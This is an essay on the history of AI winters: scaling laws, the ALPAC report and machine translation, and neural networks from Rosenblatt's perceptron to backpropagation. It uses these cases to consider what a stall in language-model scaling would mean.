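# What past AI winters suggest would follow a stall in AI scaling

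## What an AI winter is and what a scaling stall would be

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research and interest in the field fall sharply and stay low. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) counts two since the field was named in 1956, though the first is disputed. People now mention these winters when discussing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies have invested very large sums in one way of improving those models, called scaling, and nobody knows how long it will keep working.

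### How scaling works

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers train the model by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. They score the predictions with the loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that came next. Scaling means improving models by training and running them with more computing power ("compute") and more data. Developers usually make the models larger as well, because a small model can learn only a limited amount.

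Confidence in scaling owes a lot to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets ranging from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as size, data or compute grew. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that nothing else held the model back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of such a curve:

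$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is the compute (or the data, or the model size), L∞ is a floor the loss cannot go below, A is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss falls as C grows. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05 and fitted no floor. With those values, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The curve is only a pattern in measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a "local empirical model", since different experimental conditions produce different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that performance has to flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

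Returns like these look more attractive given how fast compute has grown. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips.

Since 2024 developers have also used compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and for answering questions, where a model can work through a problem at length or try many answers. The leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, has risen 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The different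 uses of compute depend on one another. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a lower loss after the initial training on text predicts better results from reinforcement learning, and that the best share of the compute budget to use for reinforcement learning rises as the budget grows. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers who plan to draw many answers from a model should train a smaller model on more text than the usual recipe recommends.

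All of this counts as scaling here. If bigger training runs on text stopped yielding worthwhile gains while reinforcement learning kept improving the best models, scaling would have changed form without stalling.

### What would count as a stall

A capability stall is a period in which the best systems stop improving, or improve far more slowly, on the tasks people care about. The most obvious cause would be that scaling up starts to bring smaller gains than the past trend predicts. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns from enlarging either the model or the dataset while holding the other fixed. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. A shortage of useful data could therefore slow progress even while compute was still plentiful.

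Progress could also slow while the curve holds, if compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and leading developers would reach that limit around 2027 on current trends. They could compensate by using more chips. But the top laboratories have been expanding faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and Epoch AI notes that this must end once they hold most of the stock. Their growth would then depend on how fast the whole industry can build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. By a crude calculation from the 2020 curve, compute growth at that rate instead of fivefold a year would cut the yearly fall in loss from about 8% to about 4.5%.

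Loss also doesn't directly measure a model's usefulness, which is what buyers care about. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) related training compute to the best scores that models could attain on six sets of test tasks, and found an S-shaped relation that levels off at the top. On four of the six, the relation stayed fairly stable from older models to newer ones. Flat scores on one test may therefore mean only that models are close to the highest score the test allows. Evidence of a stall would have to come from many tasks, including some where scores still have room to rise.

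If such a stall came, by whichever route, what do the earlier collapses suggest would happen next? The question is hypothetical, because models were still improving quickly in late 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

### Where the term "AI winter" came from

The phrase "AI winter" was first recorded during a boom. In 1984, start-ups were multiplying, large companies were opening AI groups and government money was pouring in. At the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual meeting in Austin, Texas, that year, Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced a panel on whether expectations had run too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that panel.

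McDermott sketched a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme, would collapse when its autonomous vehicles failed to drive. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would lead nowhere, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, the big companies would lose interest, funding for anything connected with AI would vanish, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott told the audience that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", so the panel publicised the term but did not coin it.

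The term "AI winter" was modeled on "nuclear winter." The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that scientists were then debating whether a nuclear war would throw up enough soot to cool the whole planet. The comparison suggests a single shock followed by a downturn that affects everyone in the field, whatever they are working on. McDermott did not expect such a downturn, or even a milder one. Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, thought an "AI dusk" more likely, with a smaller and less fragile bubble, and welcomed the idea.

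The panel also disagreed about how a collapse would happen. Roger Schank of Yale thought the press and the general public were irrelevant and worried about company presidents. He said firms were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, the presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, who could cut off research funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built one of the few AI systems in profitable use, doubted this. He thought a customer who gets something helpful, but less helpful than hoped, learns what the technology can do and keeps paying. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but enough successes to keep the government interested.

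### Losing the money and losing the progress

McDermott's worst case conflates machines failing to work with sponsors ceasing to pay, as do many later accounts. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a cycle in which progress stalls and then enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up. Quoting the 1984 passage, Mitchell puts "[funding]" where McDermott had named the Strategic Computing Initiative as the thing that collapses. The substitution is natural, but a programme can fail while the field keeps its funding, and funding can also disappear without much having failed. Schank allowed for this second possibility when he said that AI might well be capable of producing things but take more years than the companies expected.

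A funding stall is a sharp and sustained fall in money for a field, whether or not its systems are still improving. Either a funding stall or a capability stall can happen without the other, as an invented company illustrates. Lexwell sells a model that drafts contracts. Its newest version cost five times as much to train as the one before, but the lawyers who check the drafts find just as many errors as they used to. This is a capability stall without a funding stall, because the old version already saved clients money, so sales keep rising and investors keep paying for new attempts. In a second scenario, each year's model makes a third fewer errors than the last, but Lexwell had promised its investors that it would replace entire law firms by 2030. When it fails to do so, they leave, and the staff shrinks from 400 people to 30. Lexwell now has a funding stall but is still improving its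 model, because the remaining staff, working with chips that get cheaper every year, continue to remove a third of the errors annually.

The second story resembles what happened after the 1980s boom. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how AI grants became harder to get and attendance at AI conferences fell until about 1999. Over the same years, speech recognition improved enough that ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech by the end of the 1990s. The story fits scaling less well, because scaling depends on increasing spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

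Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, draws the same distinction in terms of expectations. For Senator, a boom can end in disillusionment, when inflated hopes go unmet and funders withdraw; in realism, when it subsides slowly as people learn what the technology is good for; or in explosion, when the technology meets the hopes and transforms the world. Only disillusionment brings a winter. The gap between promises and results triggers it, and that gap can widen even while results improve, if promises grow faster.

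### What to ask of each case, and when a stall is over

A past case is useful as a precedent only if it is clear what it is a precedent for, so the same questions apply to each one. Did one technique, one product, or a whole field stop? When did funding fall, and when did it come back? When did capability start to improve again, and was that due to the old method or a successor method, meaning a different technical approach?

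The last of these matters most for a forecast. If old methods tend to revive once hardware gets cheaper, people should be able to estimate roughly when a scaling stall will end from chip prices. If progress tends to require a successor method, the length of the stall depends on when somebody has the right idea and when others notice it, which can't be estimated from a price trend.

Sources disagree about how long the second AI winter lasted. An archived encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, dates it from 1987 to 1993. Senator, like Toosi and colleagues, ends it in the mid-1990s. Haigh, who holds that the winter of the 1970s never happened, calls the later one a two-decade slump. Conference attendance supports the longer estimate, since it peaked in 1986 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Depending on the dates used, the winter lasted between six and about twenty-five years. If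 a stall began in 2027, a forecaster would expect it to end by 2033 using the short figure and around 2052 using the long one.

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things, such as conference attendance, funding or capability, and from dating either the low point of a slump or the recovery years later. Counting only work labeled AI also overstates how much research stopped. When Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990, Mitchell was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications, and Communications of the ACM notes that work on neural networks, the ancestors of today's language models, continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Here, resumption means the point at which funding returns to its earlier level or capability growth returns to its earlier rate, rather than the first signs of renewed interest, and each has a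 separate date.

### Delay or lasting reprieve

Late in the 1984 panel, an audience member asked whether AI was a dead end, like dirigibles and external combustion engines, or more like television and the telephone system, which the questioner said had needed between twenty and forty years to get from the laboratory to commercial success. The panellists talked about the useful by-products of AI research but did not really answer the question, and people still disagree about it.

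Under the questioner's alternatives, a stall in scaling could be either a delay or a lasting reprieve. In a delay, advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, would still arrive, but later. In a lasting reprieve, it would not arrive for generations, if at all. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who worries about the dangers of such systems, such as Senator's example of a superhuman intelligence that threatens humanity. They would have more time to prepare for the same problem if the stall were a delay, but a lasting reprieve would justify working on something else.

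Dirigibles reached a plateau that has lasted for decades, but people could still cross the Atlantic by air because aeroplanes replaced them. Similarly, another method could produce advanced AI after scaling ended, so a lasting reprieve would require every successor method to fail or stay undiscovered for a very long time. The line between a delay and a lasting plateau is also not sharp. A thirty-year stall would count as a delay by the standard of the telephone, but many of the people now arguing about it would not live to see it end.

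## Machine translation after the ALPAC report of 1966

Machine translation is the earliest example of AI research losing most of its funding. It is also the example closest to today's language models, because nearly all of them use the transformer, a design first developed for translation.

### A dictionary, six rules and a box in a pen

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian. Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the New York Times, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate in important subject areas within five years, or perhaps three.

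Storing words turned out to be the easier part of machine translation. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins reconstructs how the program worked. Its dictionary had 250 entries, some for whole words and others for stems or endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Codes on the entries determined which of six rules the program applied. The Russian word *ugla*, for example, was entered as a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The stem could mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the program check the ending. The code on *-a* selected "angle". The ending also triggered another rule, which put "of" before the noun, so the machine printed "of angle". When the ending was *-ya*, the program translated the same stem as "coal".

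The Georgetown-IBM team built the dictionary for its 1954 demonstration around the sixty or so sentences it had chosen, most of them short statements about organic chemistry. There were no negatives, questions or sentences with more than one clause, and the rules checked only neighbouring words. With a bigger dictionary the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern, but Hutchins thinks the codes for the general sentences, such as one about a sergeant losing his civil rights, suited only this demonstration. Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract money, and it did. The CIA gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million later. Within months the researchers it funded had abandoned the 1954 coding scheme.

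The larger systems that followed still used a big bilingual dictionary and rules for choosing and ordering words, and some also analysed the grammar of each sentence. They had trouble with meaning. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired in 1951 to survey the field, gave the best-known example in 1960: "The box was in the pen" (Hutchins, 2001, *Machine translation over fifty years*).

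Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible in principle because it requires knowledge of the world. In "The box was in the pen", "pen" could mean a writing implement or an enclosure for animals or small children, and most languages have different words for the two. People choose the enclosure because they know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, since "The ink was in the pen" has the same structure but needs the other meaning. A programmer could add rules for "box", "chair" and "dog", but every other ambiguous word would need its own rules, and together they would amount to an encyclopedia.

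### What the ALPAC committee found

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were funding most American work on machine translation. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first considers whether the government needed machine translation. The committee found no shortage of human translators. One federal service, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

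ALPAC printed samples of how four systems translated the same Russian article about space biology. The Air Force's system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric". A second system often printed every candidate translation and left the choice to the reader, as in "onion/bow".

To judge the accuracy of machine translation, ALPAC relied on a study that compared people reading Russian documents in human translation, in raw machine output, and in machine output that an editor had corrected ("post-edited"). In physics, readers of the raw output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Post-editing reduced those gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, it reduced the comprehension gap only from 25%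 to 23%.

Machine translation was also slow in practice. The Air Force centre took 109 days on average to deliver a document, largely because of editing, production and queues between the steps. By comparison, the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

Post-edited machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. Its own staff translators cost $40, outside contractors $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service about $21.60. Hutchins wrote in later histories that ALPAC had found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation, but on these figures it was cheaper than staff translators and about 1.7 times the price of the Joint Publications Research Service, the cheapest option.

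Unedited machine translation cost $7.63 per 1,000 words, about $14 less than the cheapest human translation. But ALPAC estimated that each reader would need almost five extra minutes to read it, which cost 80 cents in salary. At that rate, the saving was gone by the eighteenth reader, and one agency sent most of its translations to 175 people.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It did not say that the goal was impossible, and it printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who ran the MIT project, predicting that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but that nobody could guess when. The committee recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and wanted funders to judge it as science rather than by its usefulness to translators. It also recommended funding practical improvements,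 including better ways to measure quality, faster human translation, and machine aids such as automatic glossaries. In a German army experiment, translators without such a glossary had needed 66% more time on average. Pierce later estimated the cost of the first recommendation at $2.5 million to $3 million a year across four or five centres, because of fears that the report would end support for computational linguistics as well.

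In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) accepts that the translations were poor and the return on funding was low, but faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian and ignoring businesses and other languages. He also objects that it compared the tidy sentences of the 1954 demonstration with output from systems working on unprepared text, when two of those systems were still prototypes. Finally, he criticizes the committee for stressing one translator's complaint that post-editing took as long as translating, although in its own trial eight translators found post-editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference.

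The criticism about business needs has held up best, since demand from outside the American government later kept the field going. The complaint about unfair samples matters less, because the ambiguity problem was real and researchers had described it before ALPAC met. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976), who directed the Center for Applied Linguistics, similarly thought the verdict unfair to systems that some scientists preferred to human translators. But Troike called the funding cut timely, since the existing programs had largely used up what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer. If that is right, capability stalled before the funding was cut.

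### How much money went, and for how long

ALPAC counted $19.8 million of federal spending over roughly a decade. The armed forces provided $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million, and the CIA $1.3 million directly. Hutchins thinks only $12 million to $13 million of the total paid for translation research in the United States. The rest included computer equipment, linguistics with little connection to translation, a group in Cambridge, England, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself.

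Funding had begun to fall before the report appeared. The Georgetown project received nothing after 1963, Harvard's ended in 1964, and Air Force support dropped from $2 million in fiscal year 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. The ALPAC report then led to the loss of most of the remaining funding, and Troike describes government support as virtually eliminated. In Science, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still running projects. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

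Hutchins wrote in the 1996 article that the report ended substantial funding of American research for "some twenty years". The 2001 history and *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* describe a virtual end to the research itself for over a decade. Both can be right, because research restarted before the government resumed funding it. The Texas group resumed work in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens, and American firms were selling translation software for small computers by the early 1980s. Federal interest returned only around 1992, when the Pentagon's research agency began supporting new projects. That is about 26 years after the report, so "some twenty years" is if anything a little short.

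### What carried on elsewhere

The stall was also much deeper in the United States than in some other countries. Canada's policy of bilingual government created more English-to-French work than its translators could handle, and a research group at the University of Montreal began working on machine translation in 1970. Its Météo system started translating weather forecasts in 1976 and was still doing so when Hutchins wrote in 2001. Forecasts use few words and few sentence patterns, so hardly any of them contain ambiguities like Bar-Hillel's "pen". The group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals but could not handle their long strings of nouns, and the project closed in 1981.

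Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, developed the translation system Systran. The US Air Force installed it in 1970, four years after ALPAC, and the European Commission bought an English-to-French version in 1976. Xerox staff wrote technical manuals in a restricted English that Systran could handle, which almost eliminated post-editing.

All of these systems used the old method of dictionaries and rules. It remained in use where texts were narrower, writers adapted to the machine, or readers accepted rough output, but none of these systems solved the problem of translating general text. In the 1980s the European Communities tried to solve it with Eurotra, a large multinational project that used more elaborate linguistic rules, but the project ended without a working system.

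### Translation by probability

The method that restarted progress came from speech recognition. In the 1970s IBM was looking for work that needed its large computers, and a group under Fred Jelinek began working on transcribing speech. According to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM, the group gave up on encoding linguists' knowledge. It used a large body of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another, then used those probabilities to choose between words that sounded alike. Computer-readable text was scarce, and IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence.

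In the late 1980s IBM researchers applied the same reasoning to translation. Suppose that the program has a French sentence f and wants the most probable English sentence e. By Bayes' rule, a basic result about probabilities, the probability of e given f equals P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f). The French sentence is fixed, so P(f) is the same for every candidate and the program can ignore it. It therefore looks for

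$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e}\; P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

that is, the English sentence for which the product is largest. P(e) is the probability that somebody would write that English sentence at all. It comes from a language model in the same sense as today's, though a far simpler one. P(f|e) is the probability that a translator given e would produce f.

Take the French sentence "J'ai mangé un avocat", in which *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

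| English candidate e | P(e), per billion sentences | P(f\|e) | Product, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ate a lawyer | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| I ate an avocado | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| I ate a sandwich | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The second candidate scores much higher than the other two, though nobody programmed in the fact that people don't eat lawyers. The first is a faithful translation, but English speakers hardly ever write it, and the third is common English but a bad match for the French.

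P(e) can be estimated from any large collection of English. P(f|e) requires the same text in both languages, and IBM used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Once the sentences are matched, the program has to work out which words correspond. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first it treats all three French words as equally likely translations of "house", so *maison* has a probability of one third. It then divides each French word among the English words in the paired sentence, adds up the shares, and recalculates the probabilities. *Maison* rises to a half. On the next round it rises to 0.57, because "the" appears with *la* in both pairs, which makes "house" the more likely source of *maison*. Over many rounds and millions of words, these estimates become a usable dictionary with a probability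 for each entry.

IBM's translation system, Candide, used virtually no linguistic rules. Almost half of the phrases it translated either matched the official translation or were acceptable alternatives, which Hutchins says surprised most researchers. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had already suggested using statistics in the 1949 memorandum that started American research, and some groups in the 1950s had studied Russian texts statistically. The main differences by the late 1980s were that more text and computing power were available and that a group had already seen the approach work on speech.

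Candide did not immediately displace the rule-based systems, and statistical translation became the dominant approach in research only after 2000. Hutchins attributes its rise to larger collections of translated text, free software for the basic steps, and automatic scoring of the results. The approach was also limited, because a simple language model that looks at three words at a time cannot connect "pen" with "box", which comes four words earlier in Bar-Hillel's sentence.

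### Neural translation and the transformer

Neural networks, which had by then come back into favour, removed that limit. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to condense a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second to write the translation from that list, one word at a time. On a standard English-to-French test, their system scored 34.8 and a statistical system scored 33.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with human versions.

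A fixed-length list is a poor summary of a long sentence. In the same year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention. Before writing each word of the translation, their network gave every word in the source sentence a weight, so that the most relevant words had the most influence. Google moved its public translation service to a network of this general kind in 2016. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors in the new network's translations of simple sentences than in the statistical system's.

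These networks still read one word at a time, which made training slow. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need". It uses attention to relate all the words of a sentence to one another at once, so chips can do much of the work in parallel. The network can then use "box" directly to interpret "pen", however far apart the two words are. They tested the transformer mainly on translation, and it beat the previous best English-to-German score by more than two BLEU points after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The GPT models use only the half of the transformer that writes the output, and their developers train it to continue text of any kind.

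### When it stalled, when it resumed and how good it is now

Progress in translating general text had stalled by the early 1960s, when researchers were already describing the barrier that ALPAC's samples later illustrated. It resumed nearly thirty years later, around 1990, with IBM's results from a successor method. The stall in American government funding began between 1963 and 1966 and lasted until at least 1992, when federal interest returned. Spending may have taken longer to regain its old level.

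By 2024, general-purpose language models were beating most specialised systems in the field's main annual comparison. The organisers still subtitled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and a year later they called for harder tests. For everyday text in widely used languages, human judges often rate translations by the best systems of 2025 and 2026 about as highly as professional work, and these systems usually translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly. They are weaker in languages with little written text to learn from, and in literary or specialised writing they still make mistakes that a good translator would catch.

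## Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

Neural networks, which took over machine translation in the 2010s, had already gone out of favour twice. A neural network is a collection of simple units that send numbers to one another through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Researchers show the network examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network's answers are right. Most researchers dropped this approach in the second half of the 1960s, took it up again after 1986, gradually left it in the late 1990s and returned to it in 2012.

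### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Its input was a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), these fed 512 "association units", each wired to at most 40 sensors, and the association units fed eight output units. The wiring from the sensors was fixed, so the only adjustable weights were in the single layer between the association units and the outputs.

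An output unit multiplies each incoming signal x by its weight w, adds up the results, and adds an offset b that determines how easily the unit fires. Its answer is +1 if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b > 0$$

and −1 otherwise. The learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the right answer was +1 and the unit gave −1, the machine adds each signal to its own weight and adds 1 to b. If the right answer was −1, it subtracts them instead. Either way, the same picture will score closer to the right answer next time.

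*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives a short proof that if some set of weights would sort every example correctly, this rule finds one after at most (R/γ)² mistakes. R is the size of the largest input, and γ measures how much room the best dividing line leaves between the two classes. If R is 1 and γ is 0.1, the machine makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees. The guarantee doesn't apply when no set of weights would sort every example correctly.

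### Why one layer cannot compute XOR

Consider a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. This relation is called "exclusive or", or XOR. Suppose that a single output unit has to control the light, with x₁ and x₂ standing for the switches (1 for up, 0 for down). Its weights must satisfy four conditions:

$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$$

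The first condition requires the light to be off when both switches are down, the middle two require it to be on when only one is up, and the last requires it to be off when both are up. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both inequalities, so training cannot find values that work.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. In a design Olazaran describes, the hidden unit fires only when both switches are up, and then subtracts 2 from the total that reaches the output.

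| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Hidden unit (fires above 1.5) | Total at the output | Light (on above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

This was already known in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, which also noted that extra layers could compute any such function. Networks with extra layers were hard to train because Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's answer with the right answer, and nobody knows in advance what the right answer for a hidden unit is. If the network's output is wrong, the error may come from the hidden unit's weights, the output unit's weights, or both.

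### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky had gone to school with Rosenblatt and had given up on neural networks after some early work. The two argued at conferences for years. Minsky and Seymour Papert, both of MIT, then spent most of the 1960s working out what perceptrons could not do, and published the results as *Perceptrons* in 1969.

The book's theorems covered larger problems than XOR, the example people often remember. One was parity, or deciding whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. XOR is parity for two points, and the Mark I could have computed it if suitable association units happened to be wired to both. Minsky and Papert proved that parity for a whole image requires at least one association unit that is connected to every point, whereas each unit in the Mark I was connected to at most a tenth of the image. They also proved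 that deciding whether a figure is in one piece requires units with more and more connections as the image grows. An ordinary computer program can easily do both, by counting the lit points for parity and by tracing outwards from one of them to check whether the figure is in one piece.

These proofs applied to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The book offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem for multilayer networks.

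Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He added that the single-layer machine was only a first step. The first reply is fair if the aim is to imitate human vision, but it matters little if the aim is to build a useful machine. The second turned out to be right, but in 1970 Block couldn't support it with a method for training machines with more layers.

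### How far the book caused the decline

The dates don't fit well with a common account, repeated in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), that Minsky and Papert's result put researchers off. The two main American projects besides Rosenblatt's had both ended by about 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had looked for a way to train several layers and, as Widrow told Olazaran, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". It moved on to antennas that learned to ignore interference. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money and ideas at about the same time, hired one of Minsky's students, and began building a robot controlled by conventional programs.

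Rosenblatt carried on but could not get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

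Minsky's influence began before 1969, because the arguments were well known from the conference debates and Minsky had been a consultant to Rosen's group. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and a wish to stop money going to applications he still considered misguided. He also said that the field had wrongly taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. Minsky had sounded less regretful in 1981, telling an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those".

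The sociologist Olazaran argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that nothing in Minsky and Papert's theorems required anyone to abandon multilayer networks. According to the paper, the "official history", in which Minsky and Papert had shown progress to be impossible, took hold because it helped to legitimise symbolic AI, the rival approach of writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols. This explains why people read so much into the book better than it explains why researchers left the field, since those Olazaran interviewed gave the technical reason that they couldn't train a second layer.

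The book probably did more to prolong the decline than to start it. Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM shows how thoroughly neural networks disappeared from teaching. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely adopted of the 1970s, never mentioned them. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in her 1983 textbook, writing that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success. Students who learned AI from these books had no reason to look for the missing training method.

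### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in Nature in 1986, changed this. A unit that either fires or doesn't is hard to train, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Backpropagation needs units whose output rises smoothly, commonly along the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A small change in any weight then slightly changes the final error, and calculus gives the size of that change.

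Take the smallest possible case, an input x feeding one hidden unit h = σ(ux), which feeds one output y = σ(vh). If the target is t and the error is E = ½(y − t)², the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial v} = (y-t)\,y(1-y)\,h$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial u} = (y-t)\,y(1-y)\,v\,h(1-h)\,x$$

The two formulas begin with the same factors. The program therefore computes their product once, at the output, then passes it back to the hidden unit by multiplying it by the weight v. With x = 1, u = 0, v = 1 and a target of 0, the output is 0.62, and the two derivatives are about 0.073 for v and 0.037 for u. The program therefore lowers both weights slightly, v by about twice as much as u, and moves on to the next example.

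The same procedure works for any number of layers, and one backward sweep gives the adjustment for every weight. Finding the adjustments by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs per step for a network with a million weights.

Backpropagation had no guarantee like the perceptron's. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, which shows that deciding whether any weights fit a set of examples is NP-complete even for a network of two hidden units and one output, all simple threshold units. This means there is probably no method that is fast in every case. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and backpropagation often works in practice. Researchers in the 1960s had wanted a multilayer rule as dependable as the single-layer one, and progress resumed when people accepted a rule without that guarantee.

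### Reading cheques, and losing favour again

Bell Labs had begun applying neural networks to handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. The group used convolutional networks, in which a small set of weights scans the whole image for a feature such as an edge, so the network can recognise it wherever it appears. Rosenblatt's perceptron had needed examples of a square on both the left and the right to recognise it in both places. In 1996 the company NCR built the Bell Labs system into its commercial cheque-reading machines, and by 1998 the system was reading several million cheques a day.

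Neural networks fell out of fashion despite having yielded a working product. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that they attracted a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s. One reason was competition from support vector machines, another learning method from Bell Labs, which did about as well on the small datasets of the time. Training a support vector machine always led to the same best solution, while training a neural network could produce a different solution each time.

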